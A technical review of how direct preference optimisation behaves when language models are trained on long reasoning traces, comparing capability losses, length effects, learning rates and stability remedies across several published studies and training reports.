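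| Benchmark | Before | DPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.5 | 77.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 65.7 | 66.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.2 | 64.2 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 72.8 | 59.7 | 74.5 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended technical questions) | 78.9 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| Average | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

The DPO run's average without IFEval rose from 71.3 to 73.7, so the model did not collapse, but its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell by 13 points. That drop is too large to be noise, since IFEval has about 540 prompts and therefore a standard error of about two points. The one-point difference between DPO and LD-DPO on AIME means little because the test has only 30 problems.

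The model also lost this ability even though about 4,000 of the training questions were instruction-following tasks, so we can't attribute the loss simply to the skill being missing from the training data.

### Verbosity is a weak explanation

Tian and colleagues attribute the drop on IFEval to DPO's bias towards long responses, which makes answers redundant. Their length measurements only weakly support this explanation. The average IFEval answer grew from 1,073 tokens to 1,363 under DPO and 1,307 under LD-DPO. The LD-DPO answers were only 4 per cent shorter than the DPO answers, yet scored 14.8 points higher. They were 22 per cent longer than the original model's answers and still scored slightly better. On LiveCodeBench, both trained models averaged about 12,700 tokens, but LD-DPO scored 2.9 points higher.

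The average length doesn't show whether a few answers never end. If these runaway answers reached 32,000 tokens, they would account for the whole increase in length under DPO even if they made up only 1 per cent of cases. They would then be far too rare to explain a 13-point drop, unless the other answers became shorter.

It seems more likely that the length gap affected what the model learned. Suppose a chosen trace has 8,000 tokens and a rejected one has 6,000, and every token in both has gained 0.01 nats. DPO gives this pair a margin of 2 and a weight of 0.12, although the model has learned nothing about which trace is better. With α at 0.3, LD-DPO gives it a margin of 0.6 and a weight of 0.35. LD-DPO therefore removes 70 per cent of the margin caused by the length gap but keeps 90 per cent of the total token weight (12,600 of 14,000). If both traces had 8,000 tokens, the two losses would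 be identical. A smaller sum is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement on IFEval.

A second explanation is that LD-DPO protects the ends of responses. An R1 response consists of reasoning followed by a final answer, and IFEval checks the final answer. When the rejected response is the longer one, plain DPO lowers the probability of its final answer at full strength, while LD-DPO does so at 30 per cent strength. Damping the same number of tokens at random positions would help to separate this effect from the effect on the margin.

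The result also does not fully fit Lu and colleagues' experiments, in which IFEval scores collapsed when every chosen response was shorter than the rejected one, but not when every chosen response was longer. In Tian and colleagues' data, the chosen response is longer on average. But it is probably shorter in many individual pairs, and the published results do not separate the two groups.

Tian and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that DPO on long traces can reduce a model's capabilities and that correcting for the length gap can prevent this, though they report only one run of each method. They plot the loss and the share of training pairs that the model ranks correctly, but not gradient norms or KL divergence, so the experiment can't show whether DPO did the damage through large gradients or policy divergence.

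### Answers that never arrive

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report a far more severe failure in *Marco-o1 v2*, where they tried to teach long reasoning to small models. They built reasoning paths with a tree search in which one large model wrote the steps and another checked them. They first trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on correct paths through SFT, then applied DPO with correct paths as chosen responses and wrong ones as rejected responses.

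After DPO, the model often repeated itself or kept reconsidering without producing a final answer. Yin and colleagues then added remedies one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. Each table cell gives the score in per cent, followed by the percentage of cases with no answer in the required format.

| Training | MATH | Blocksworld (planning) | Multi-IF, English (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.4 (5.4) | 12.4 (1.8) | 76.6 (1.7) |
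| DPO | 41.8 (31.8) | 2.0 (93.6) | 6.3 (90.9) |
| + shortest correct paths | 28.0 (46.4) | 6.8 (44.6) | 44.7 (44.7) |
| + conservative DPO | 48.6 (15.0) | 4.4 (47.4) | 66.4 (15.6) |
| + SFT loss | 48.6 (8.6) | 8.6 (9.0) | 78.9 (1.9) |
| + masked shared openings | 51.0 (5.8) | 12.6 (10.2) | 77.2 (1.9) |

Scores fell after DPO mainly because the model failed to finish its responses with an answer. Dividing each score by the share of cases with an answer gives about 69 per cent on the English instructions after DPO, compared with 78 per cent before. On MATH, the adjusted score rose from 54 to 61 per cent, probably because the unanswered problems were the harder ones. The model therefore seems to have kept much of its underlying ability.

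DPO might cause this because a rejected path also contains an answer. Training pushes down the probability of every token in that path, including the phrase that introduces the answer and the marker that ends the response. Training on the chosen path pushes the probability of the same phrase up, but in a different context, so the two effects may not cancel. Im and colleagues found end markers among the tokens that lost the most probability in one of their models, which fits this explanation.

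The first remedy uses the longest correct paths for SFT and the shortest for DPO. It roughly halved the no-answer rate on planning and English instructions but made MATH much worse. If the wrong paths stayed as long as before, shortening the chosen paths would create more pairs in which the rejected response is longer than the chosen one. Gradient entanglement lowers the probability of the chosen response when the length difference runs in this direction, and Lu and colleagues saw IFEval scores collapse under the same condition.

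Yin and colleagues also compared DPO on long, medium and short paths. With long paths, the model gave no answer to 22.4 per cent of the English instructions and 28.4 per cent of the MATH problems. With short paths, these figures were 4.0 and 16.2 per cent. On AIME the rate was instead higher with short paths, at 60.0 per cent against 51.7 per cent with long paths, and on planning it was about 6 per cent at every length. The comparison does not isolate the effect of total length, because it does not hold the gap between chosen and rejected paths fixed. Its figures also conflict with the main results. In the table above, the no-answer rate on planning with short paths is 44.6 per cent, so the two sets of runs must have differed in some other way.

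Conservative DPO, the second addition, treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. Its loss is

$$\ell_\epsilon = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

and the derivative with respect to the margin is $\epsilon - \sigma(-m)$. The gradient is zero when the pair weight of ordinary DPO would equal ε, at a margin of 2.2 if ε is 0.1. Above that, the loss pulls the margin back down. A badly misranked pair still has almost its full weight of $1-\epsilon$. The change raised MATH from 28.0 to 48.6 per cent, even though it hardly limits the largest gradients. That suggests the damage came partly from margins growing too large, although ordinary DPO already gives such pairs very little weight.

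Adding an SFT loss on the chosen path roughly doubled the planning score and brought the English instruction score slightly above its level before DPO. Yin and colleagues argue that this loss keeps DPO from overwriting what the model learned in SFT. The SFT loss also directly raises the probability of the answer phrase and the end marker. Giving it a weight of 0.5 cut the no-answer rate on planning from 47.4 to 12.8 per cent, and the weight of 1 that Yin and colleagues adopted cut it to 9.0 per cent.

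The last remedy masks the opening tokens that both paths share. The gradients of these tokens already cancel exactly in both DPO and conservative DPO, because both losses depend only on the margin. Masking them can therefore change the results only through the SFT term (if the mask applies there too), numerical error or chance. The small improvements in the last row are not evidence that shared openings harm DPO.

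With all the remedies in place, preference training brought almost no net benefit. The model performed about as well as it had after SFT, but its AIME score was lower, at 8.0 per cent compared with 15.0.

Training on long traces can damage small models even without DPO. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of Llama model on Sky-T1, a set of traces from a larger reasoning model, using SFT alone. Its score on the English instructions fell from 76.2 to 31.6 per cent, and its planning score from 10.0 to 2.0. SFT has no pair weight, margin or rejected response, so at least some of the trouble small models have with long reasoning does not come from the DPO loss. Yin and colleagues do not report the learning rate, β or number of steps for their DPO runs, so it is hard to judge whether milder settings would have avoided the failure.

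### A loss with a separate target for the chosen response

In *Light-R1*, Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained on even longer traces and report no such failure, but their "DPO" stage did not use the DPO loss. They first used SFT to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 76,000 mathematics problems and then on 3,000 harder ones. For the preference stage, the chosen responses were correct ones from DeepSeek-R1, and the rejected responses were incorrect ones from the model itself. Some rejected responses reached 32,000 tokens or more, so the team used software that splits a single sequence across several processors.

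The loss was noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which other researchers had published in 2024. In its form for pairs, with $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, it is

$$\ell_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

The derivative with respect to the chosen reward is $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(r_w) - \sigma(-r_w)$, which is zero when $r_w$ is log 2, or about 0.69. NCA therefore raises the chosen reward when it is below this value and lowers it when it is above. The rejected response has a separate weight, $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(r_l)$, which shrinks as the response becomes less probable.

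NCA differs from DPO when both responses lose probability. Under DPO, the loss on such a pair can still fall as long as the rejected response loses more. Under NCA, a falling chosen reward strengthens the gradient that raises the chosen response's probability, whatever happens to the rejected one. This counteracts likelihood displacement and stops the difference in length between the two responses from shifting a shared margin.

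Rewards in NCA still depend on total length, because each is a sum over tokens. With β at 0.1, a trace reaches the target reward when its log-probability rises by 6.9 nats, which is only 0.0007 per token for a trace of 10,000 tokens. A gain of 0.002 per token would give a reward of 2, and the initial upward push on the trace's probability would become a slightly stronger downward one. On long traces, NCA's gradients might therefore change direction often without moving the model far. This follows from the formula, but would need a measurement to confirm it.

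Wen and colleagues do not explain why they chose NCA when they describe this stage, and they do not compare it with ordinary DPO. The AIME 2024 score rose from 73.0 to 75.8 per cent, AIME 2025 fell from 64.3 to 63.4 and GPQA rose from 60.6 to 61.8. These changes are small. Wen and colleagues found that repeated tests of one model on AIME differed by more than three points when they sampled 16 or fewer answers per problem, and by around one point when they sampled 64.

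Wen and colleagues' model lost some capability before the preference stage, when its GPQA score fell from 64.3 to 60.6 per cent during the second round of SFT. The preference stage recovered a little of that loss. They did not test instruction-following.

They also trained a second preference model after accidentally removing special tokens from the rejected responses in its training data. It scored 74.7 per cent on AIME 2024, close to the correctly trained model, and they merged its weights into the final release. A benchmark of final answers in mathematics may therefore not reveal a formatting error in the training data.

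### Whole reports as responses

*Deep-Reporter* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used plain DPO to train models that search for text and images and write illustrated research reports. A proprietary model produced the chosen traces, which the researchers filtered for quality, and the model being trained produced the rejected ones. The roughly 8,000 pairs had sequences averaging 6,946 tokens. The researchers used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and trained only a small set of added weights. When they did the same for SFT, these weights were about 0.4 per cent of the model's total. One pass through the pairs in batches of 64 takes about 125 steps.

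Models were scored by how often their reports matched or beat an expert-edited reference report across 247 tasks. DPO lowered Qwen3-32B's overall score from 27.2 to 18.4, while SFT on the curated traces raised it to 37.9. DPO raised the scores of the other two models only slightly, from 13.7 to 14.5 for Qwen3-8B and from 6.9 to 8.1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Ye and colleagues blame the coarse training signal. Choosing and placing an image takes only a few tokens in a long trace, and a single preference label does not indicate which tokens matter. This may explain why DPO failed to teach the use of images. It doesn't explain the decline of the 32B model, whose score for images and their integration barely moved, from 12.2 to 11.6. Its scores fell more for how well sections followed their descriptions and checklists (38.5 to 19.8) and for the coherence and fluency of the whole report (30.9 to 23.6).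 The reports did not get longer.

The training log of this model allows a rough estimate of how far the pairs had moved. The final loss was 0.024, and if every pair had the same margin, it would be

$$m = -\log\left(e^{0.024} - 1\right) \approx 3.7$$

If the margins varied, their average would be higher. At a margin of 3.7, the pair weight is about 0.024, one-twentieth of its initial value. The summed log-ratios of the two responses then differ by 37 nats, which is only about 0.005 nats per token over 6,946 tokens.

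By the end, nearly all the pairs were therefore close to saturation and the model ranked almost 100 per cent of them correctly, but its reports still got worse. This seems to count against the suggestion, from the derivation of the gradient, that long pairs which the model keeps misranking are the most likely source of harmful drift.

The origin of the responses may matter more. When a stronger model writes every chosen response and the trained model writes every rejected one, style alone is enough to tell them apart. DPO can then lower the loss by making the model's usual writing less likely, including its good parts. Wen and colleagues combined the same two sources without obvious harm. But their model had already learned to imitate R1 through SFT, so its style was probably closer to the chosen responses, and NCA would have kept the probability of those responses from falling. Ye and colleagues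 appear to have applied DPO directly to the original models.

### Gains with a solver

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that plain DPO worked well in *Sequent-Prover*. They trained Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to translate problems into formal logic, run the Z3 solver and revise their work based on its output. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, wrote the training traces. Chosen traces used the solver soundly and reached the right answer. Rejected traces were wrong or unfinished, or reached the right answer with weak formal support.

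Ganguly and colleagues used long traces, though shorter than R1's. They discarded any pair that exceeded 8,192 tokens including the prompt, and they excluded the solver's output when calculating a response's probability. They clipped gradients at a norm of 1 and trained for two passes with β at 0.1.

They tested each model four times on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt and the share of problems the model solved in all four, both in per cent.

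| Model | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, single attempt | 85.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| 4B, all four attempts | 64.1 | 89.2 | 91.7 |
| 9B, single attempt | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.7 |
| 9B, all four attempts | 85.8 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| 27B, single attempt | 99.1 | 98.9 | 99.5 |
| 27B, all four attempts | 97.7 | 97.1 | 98.6 |

Most of the improvement in the two smaller models came from SFT, and scores so close to 100 leave little room to detect further gains. As a control, Ganguly and colleagues replaced the DPO stage of the 4B model with more SFT, using the same amount of computation, and compared the results on five harder benchmarks. DPO scored 60.3 per cent on single attempts and further SFT scored 59.1 per cent. The shares of problems solved in all four attempts were almost equal, at 43.9 and 44.0 per cent respectively. At these lengths, DPO was safe on the measured tasks but had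 little benefit over more SFT.

DPO also reduced the number of tokens per attempt in all three models, by 14 per cent in the largest. On one dataset, many rejected traces kept calling the solver without finishing, so the model learned from the preference data to stop. Yin and colleagues' rejected paths instead ended with a wrong answer, and their model became less likely to finish. DPO's effect on response length seems to depend on what the rejected responses have in common, as well as on the form of the loss.

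### What separates the cases

Neither the learning rate nor the number of steps accounts for the pattern. Tian and colleagues and Ganguly and colleagues used the same learning rate, β and batch size, and in each study one teacher model wrote both the chosen and rejected responses. Ganguly and colleagues had about 3,500 traces available as rejected responses. If each supplied one pair, training took at most about 220 steps, a tenth as many as in Tian and colleagues' runs. The extra steps might explain why only Tian and colleagues found harm, but Qwen3-32B deteriorated in *Deep-Reporter* after about 125 steps. Its learning rate was ten times higher than in the other two studies, though the rates are not directly comparable because its training changed only a small set of added weights.

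The choice of benchmarks matches the results more closely:

| Study and loss | Length of training text | Author of chosen and rejected responses | Effect on following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, DPO | About 5,500 to 8,500 tokens on average | DeepSeek-R1 for both | IFEval fell from 72.8 to 59.7 |
| Yin and colleagues, DPO | Reasoning paths of varied length | Search with two large models for both | English Multi-IF fell from 76.6 to 6.3 |
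| Ye and colleagues, DPO, 32B model | 6,946 tokens on average | Proprietary model; model in training | Adherence to the plan fell from 38.5 to 19.8 |
| Wen and colleagues, NCA | Some rejected responses of 32,000 tokens or more | DeepSeek-R1; model in training | Not tested |
| Ganguly and colleagues, DPO | At most 8,192 tokens, with prompt | DeepSeek-V4 Flash for both | Not tested |

All three studies that measured instruction-following found a large drop after plain DPO, though in *Deep-Reporter* it affected only one of three models. The two studies that found no obvious harm mainly tested whether final answers were correct. Plain DPO also improved that kind of score in Tian and colleagues' experiment, raising AIME by 2.7 points, but IFEval fell by 13. If they had tested only mathematics, science and programming, their DPO run would have looked harmless too.

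## Reports from full post-training runs

Teams that train complete models often report which form of DPO they used and how their benchmark scores changed. Some of these reports cover longer responses and more preference pairs than most experiments do. But a team usually changes the data, the loss and the learning rate together, publishes only the settings it kept, and says little about runs that failed. Reports on reasoning models are also scarce. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, note that most recent efforts to build such models left out preference training, and name SmolLM3 as an exception.

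### Sudden collapse on short responses

The clearest description of run collapse comes from experiments at Meta. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and on chat requests, where a reward model ranked the responses. They compared DPO on a fixed dataset with online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new responses during training, and often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge. Responses were limited to 2,048 tokens for mathematics and 1,024 for chat, so runs can collapse without long reasoning traces.

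Their remedy was to raise ε, a small constant in the Adam optimiser. Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\hat m$ and $\hat v$ are running averages of the gradient and its square. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that if ε is too small, Adam takes steps of nearly constant size even when the gradient is close to zero, so noise moves the weights.

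A rough calculation supports this. If a gradient of norm 1 is spread evenly over 8 billion weights, each weight's gradient is about $10^{-5}$ in size. The table gives the step for a steady gradient, as a fraction of the learning rate, at the two values of ε used for chat and for mathematics.

| Gradient norm | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

With the small ε, a hundredfold drop in the gradient hardly changes the step. With the large one, the step shrinks about ninetyfold.

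This explanation attributes the collapses to small gradients, whereas long responses are said to cause instability through large ones. The remedy, a larger ε, also supports this explanation. It makes the step depend on the size of the gradient again, so an unusually large gradient has more influence than it would under ordinary Adam, at least up to the clipping threshold of 1. If large gradients had caused the collapses, raising ε should have done little to prevent them. However, a larger ε also makes every step smaller, which may account for part of the benefit. Lanchantin and colleagues note that it slows convergence and that a higher learning rate or clipping threshold can compensate, but they publish no side-by-side runs with different values of ε.

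Long responses could still cause this kind of collapse. A batch of long pairs that the model already ranks correctly produces a tiny gradient, which Adam scales back up to a full step. The harm would come from saturation rather than an oversized gradient. Nobody seems to have tested this by varying response length.

### A reference model that falls behind

Lanchantin and colleagues saw a different failure in online DPO on mathematics. When they left the reference model fixed instead of regularly replacing it with the current model, the responses sometimes became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Faster training also raised the risk. Early in training, shorter answers were more often correct, which led the model in the collapsed run to write excessively short ones. In stable runs, responses gradually became longer. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect that a major cause of the collapse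 was the distribution of response lengths, which had one peak at very short responses and another at very long ones.

The length-gap effect may explain why a fixed reference made this worse. On responses that the current model writes, the summed log-ratio is positive on average and grows with length. Suppose it is 0.05 nats per token for both correct and wrong responses, and β is 0.1. If the correct response has 500 tokens and the wrong one 1,500, the margin is

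$$0.1 \times 0.05 \times (500 - 1{,}500) = -5$$

and the pair weight is 0.993. If the lengths are the other way round, the weight is 0.007. Pairs that favour a short response then have about 150 times the weight of pairs that favour a long one, and each update makes the next batch of responses shorter.

Replacing the reference with the current model resets every log-ratio to zero and every pair weight to one half. The fully online runs did this at every step. This removed the distortion of the pair weights but didn't change the sum over tokens in the gradient, and training became more stable. So at these lengths, the margin seems to have been a bigger problem than the size of the sum.

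### Capability loss after chat training

The same experiments produced a large capability loss with short responses. After online DPO on chat requests alone, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. A model that had reached 58.7 per cent through DPO on mathematics dropped to 33.3 per cent after further training on chat.

Training on chat and mathematics requests together gave 57.3 per cent on MATH-500 and improved the chat scores. This run used the same β and learning rate as the chat-only runs and also kept its reference model fixed. The Adam and length settings differed somewhat, but the lack of mathematics data is the most obvious explanation for the drop in score after chat-only training. A drop in benchmark scores after DPO is therefore weak evidence about response length unless the training data cover the skill being tested.

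### How averaging became a standard choice

The Allen Institute for AI adopted length-normalised DPO for its open models in 2024, after a comparison described in *Tulu 3* (2024). The team trained an early SFT model on UltraFeedback, again with a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, and averaged the scores over a set of benchmarks. These are the DPO runs, all with a batch size of 32:

| Loss | β | Learning rate | Passes through the data | Average score |
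|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
| DPO | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised | 15 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 57.3 |

SimPO scored 51.8 and 52.9 in two runs. The Tulu team concluded that only length-normalised DPO improved on the SFT model, and tuned it further. The table doesn't show that length normalisation caused the improvement. With the same learning rate and three passes, plain DPO matched length-normalised DPO with β at 10 and beat it with β at 2 or 5. Length-normalised DPO scored higher than plain DPO when the team cut the number of passes or the learning rate, but they did not try either change with plain DPO.

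The four runs that differ only in β are more informative. Runs with a lower β scored lower, and the model lost almost nine points with β at 2. The damage was therefore greatest in the run with the smallest initial gradients. As in the Pythia runs of Rafailov and colleagues, this fits steady drift rather than oversized gradients. The SimPO run that collapsed for Lu and colleagues also combined a low β with three passes over the data.

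A low β can also make results less repeatable. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment* (2024), which used responses of about 120 tokens, found that lowering β raised plain DPO's scores but increased the variation between runs, which the researchers describe as instability. Length-normalised DPO also benefited from a lower β, contrary to the Tulu result. The two findings may be compatible, because shorter responses need a smaller β when the loss is averaged.

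Meng and colleagues later added length normalisation to plain DPO. It significantly improved only the Mistral base model, whose training data had a strong length bias. They suggest that DPO needs the correction less than SimPO does because DPO's reference model already sets a different target margin for each pair. Their result suggests that length normalisation mainly corrects the length gap, at least for chat responses.

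The Tulu team's stated reason was also to reduce the length bias common in human and model preferences. Other researchers have since used the recipe. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains an OLMo 2 model using the averaged loss with a β of 5, while its standard DPO setting sums over tokens. The OLMo 2 experiment kept only pairs in which both sequences were shorter than 2,048 tokens, so it could not reveal a problem with long responses.

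### Reasoning models trained with an averaged loss

Olmo 3 applied the averaged loss to longer text. Ettinger and colleagues trained Think models, which write out their reasoning, and Instruct models, which answer directly. The maximum sequence length was 16,000 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter models and 8,000 for the 32-billion-parameter Think model. All used a β of 5 and made one pass through 150,000 to 260,000 pairs.

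For the Think models, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and the far weaker Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's traces made the Olmo model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it. The 7B Think model gained about 2.2 points on average across 17 benchmark scores. Its score rose from 57.6 to 62.7 per cent on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and from 67.8 to 75.1 per cent on LiveCodeBench (programming), but fell by two points on MATH.

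The Olmo 3 pairs also differed from those in *Deep-Reporter*, where the model being trained wrote the rejected responses. Other models wrote both responses in each Olmo 3 pair, so training was less likely to suppress Olmo 3's usual way of writing.

When Tian and colleagues applied plain DPO to long traces, instruction following suffered most. In Olmo 3, it declined slightly in the Think models but mostly improved in the Instruct models. IFEval and IFBench both test how well models follow instructions that can be checked, but the Olmo team did not use IFBench during development. The scores are percentages.

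| Model | IFEval before DPO | After DPO | IFBench before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 77.9 | 75.9 | 30.0 | 28.3 |
| Think 32B | 83.7 | 82.3 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Instruct 7B | 81.7 | 82.0 | 27.4 | 29.3 |
| Instruct 32B | 87.7 | 87.3 | 29.7 | 36.3 |

Each drop is small enough to be chance, but all four Think scores fell and three of the four Instruct scores rose. Trace length could explain this, but so could the training data, since the Instruct pairs also included conversations of several turns and responses ranked by a judge model. The drops of one to three points are far smaller than the 13-point drop that Tian and colleagues saw on IFEval. Olmo 3 differed from their run in its loss function, data, learning rate and starting model, so we can't tell which difference protected it. Reinforcement learning later raised the 7B Think model's IFEval score to 88.2 per cent.

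### An apparent loss caused by a token limit

*Limite 1B* describes DPO on still longer sequences. The company Paradigma trained a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics and ran DPO on the mathematics pairs from the Olmo 3 dataset. Every pair fitted within 65,536 tokens, so they truncated none. They also averaged because of the length gap, and they do not mention large gradients or unstable training.

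They tested the model before and after DPO with two limits on the length of an answer. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Limit 61,440: before DPO | After DPO | Limit 126,976: before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 91.3 |
| HMMT February 2026 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 74.2 |
| BeyondAIME | 57.2 | 52.3 | 59.4 | 66.0 |
| ArXivMath May 2026 | 20.1 | 15.4 | 20.5 | 24.7 |

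With the lower limit, DPO appeared to make the model worse on four of seven benchmarks, three of which are in the table. With the higher limit, it raised scores on all seven by 4 to 9 points. After DPO, the answers were 19 to 59 per cent longer. On ArXivMath, which draws on research papers, they averaged about 65,000 tokens under the higher limit, so many must have been too long for the lower one. The lower limit therefore made the increase in length look like a loss of mathematical ability.

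The next stage, reinforcement learning, confirms this reading. It raised accuracy on BeyondAIME by 13 points under the lower limit but did not raise it under the higher one, while the average answer shrank from about 49,500 to 30,500 tokens. Other studies of long traces could contain the same error if they report results under only one limit.

The averaged loss removes length from the margin, but it did not keep the answers short. If the better author in the pairs writes longer traces, a model can still learn to do the same. Paradigma does not give separate lengths for the chosen and rejected responses, so it is unclear whether this happened.

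All seven benchmarks are mathematical. Paradigma describes the model as only lightly trained to follow instructions, and gives an example in which the final version answers a question about photosynthesis with a passage about cell division. These results therefore cannot show whether DPO reduced any of the model's abilities outside mathematics.

### Learning rates and the number of steps

These recipes mainly guard against instability by limiting how far the weights can move. Under Adam, a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate at each step. In the six runs below, the learning rate rises linearly at the start and then falls linearly, so a weight that always moves in the same direction moves a total of about half the peak learning rate times the number of updates. The number of updates is calculated from the number of pairs and the batch size, except for Limite, which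 reports it.

| Run | Peak learning rate | Updates | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,120 | 0.0005 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,610 | 0.0003 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,030 | 0.001 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,170 | 0.00005 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32B | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 1,560 | 0.00005 |
| Limite, 1B | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 140 | 0.0002 |

The two 7B Olmo models had the same loss, β and maximum length, yet the Think model's weights could move only about a twentieth as far. Ettinger and colleagues chose the learning rates by testing several, so the Think model presumably did worse with higher ones, possibly because the same drift per token does more harm in a 20,000-token answer than in a 500-token one. Limite is a partial counterexample, because it writes even longer answers and improved with about four times as much movement as the 7B Think model. But it is much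 smaller, and small models generally tolerate higher learning rates.

The best evidence for training briefly is the Tulu comparison, in which cutting training from three passes to one, with everything else fixed, added 3.9 points. Ettinger and colleagues also found that performance rose with more preference training up to a point that depended on the task, and then fell, so they tuned the size of the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall when they measured performance against KL divergence.

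More training steps are not harmful in themselves. In *Tulu 3*, adding pairs with new prompts kept improving the model. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by reusing its prompts did not help on average and slightly lowered the GSM8K score. The best learning rate also depended on the data. For the 70B model, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gave a score 1.6 points higher than 2 × 10⁻⁷ on one data mixture and 3.2 points lower on another.

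### Clipping, likelihood terms and averaged checkpoints

There is less evidence for the other safeguards. Lanchantin and colleagues clipped gradients at a norm of 1 for mathematics and 0.1 for chat, but did not compare thresholds. The Limite team lowered its threshold to 0.02 in a later reinforcement-learning run to limit spikes. That run still collapsed after its best checkpoint, which the team attributes to the model moving too far from the older version that generated its training responses. Strict clipping evidently does not prevent drift over many steps.

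Adding an SFT loss on the chosen response has given mixed results. It helped Yin and colleagues restore missing answers, but Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it in online DPO on mathematics. They note that the chosen responses in their runs were not losing much probability anyway. Both results make sense if the loss helps only when likelihood displacement is occurring.

When Lanchantin and colleagues averaged this term over the tokens of each response, it tended to favour short responses. They found the length-normalised version of GRPO less stable for a similar reason, since dividing by length weakens the gradient from long responses. They did not test DPO with averaged log-ratios, so these findings concern only GRPO and the added term.

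Averaging checkpoint weights is common in the training stages around DPO, but its effect on DPO itself is unknown. The Olmo team merged two SFT checkpoints, and the Limite team started DPO from the average of the last five checkpoints of the previous stage. The only direct comparison in *Limite 1B* is from the end of pretraining, where a model made by averaging the weights of three runs scored 80.2 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 71.6 to 74.6 for the separate runs. Later the team averaged models from before and after SFT to keep new skills without losing behaviour learned through reinforcement learning. Averaging a DPO model with its starting point would be a natural way to limit policy divergence, but neither team reports trying it.
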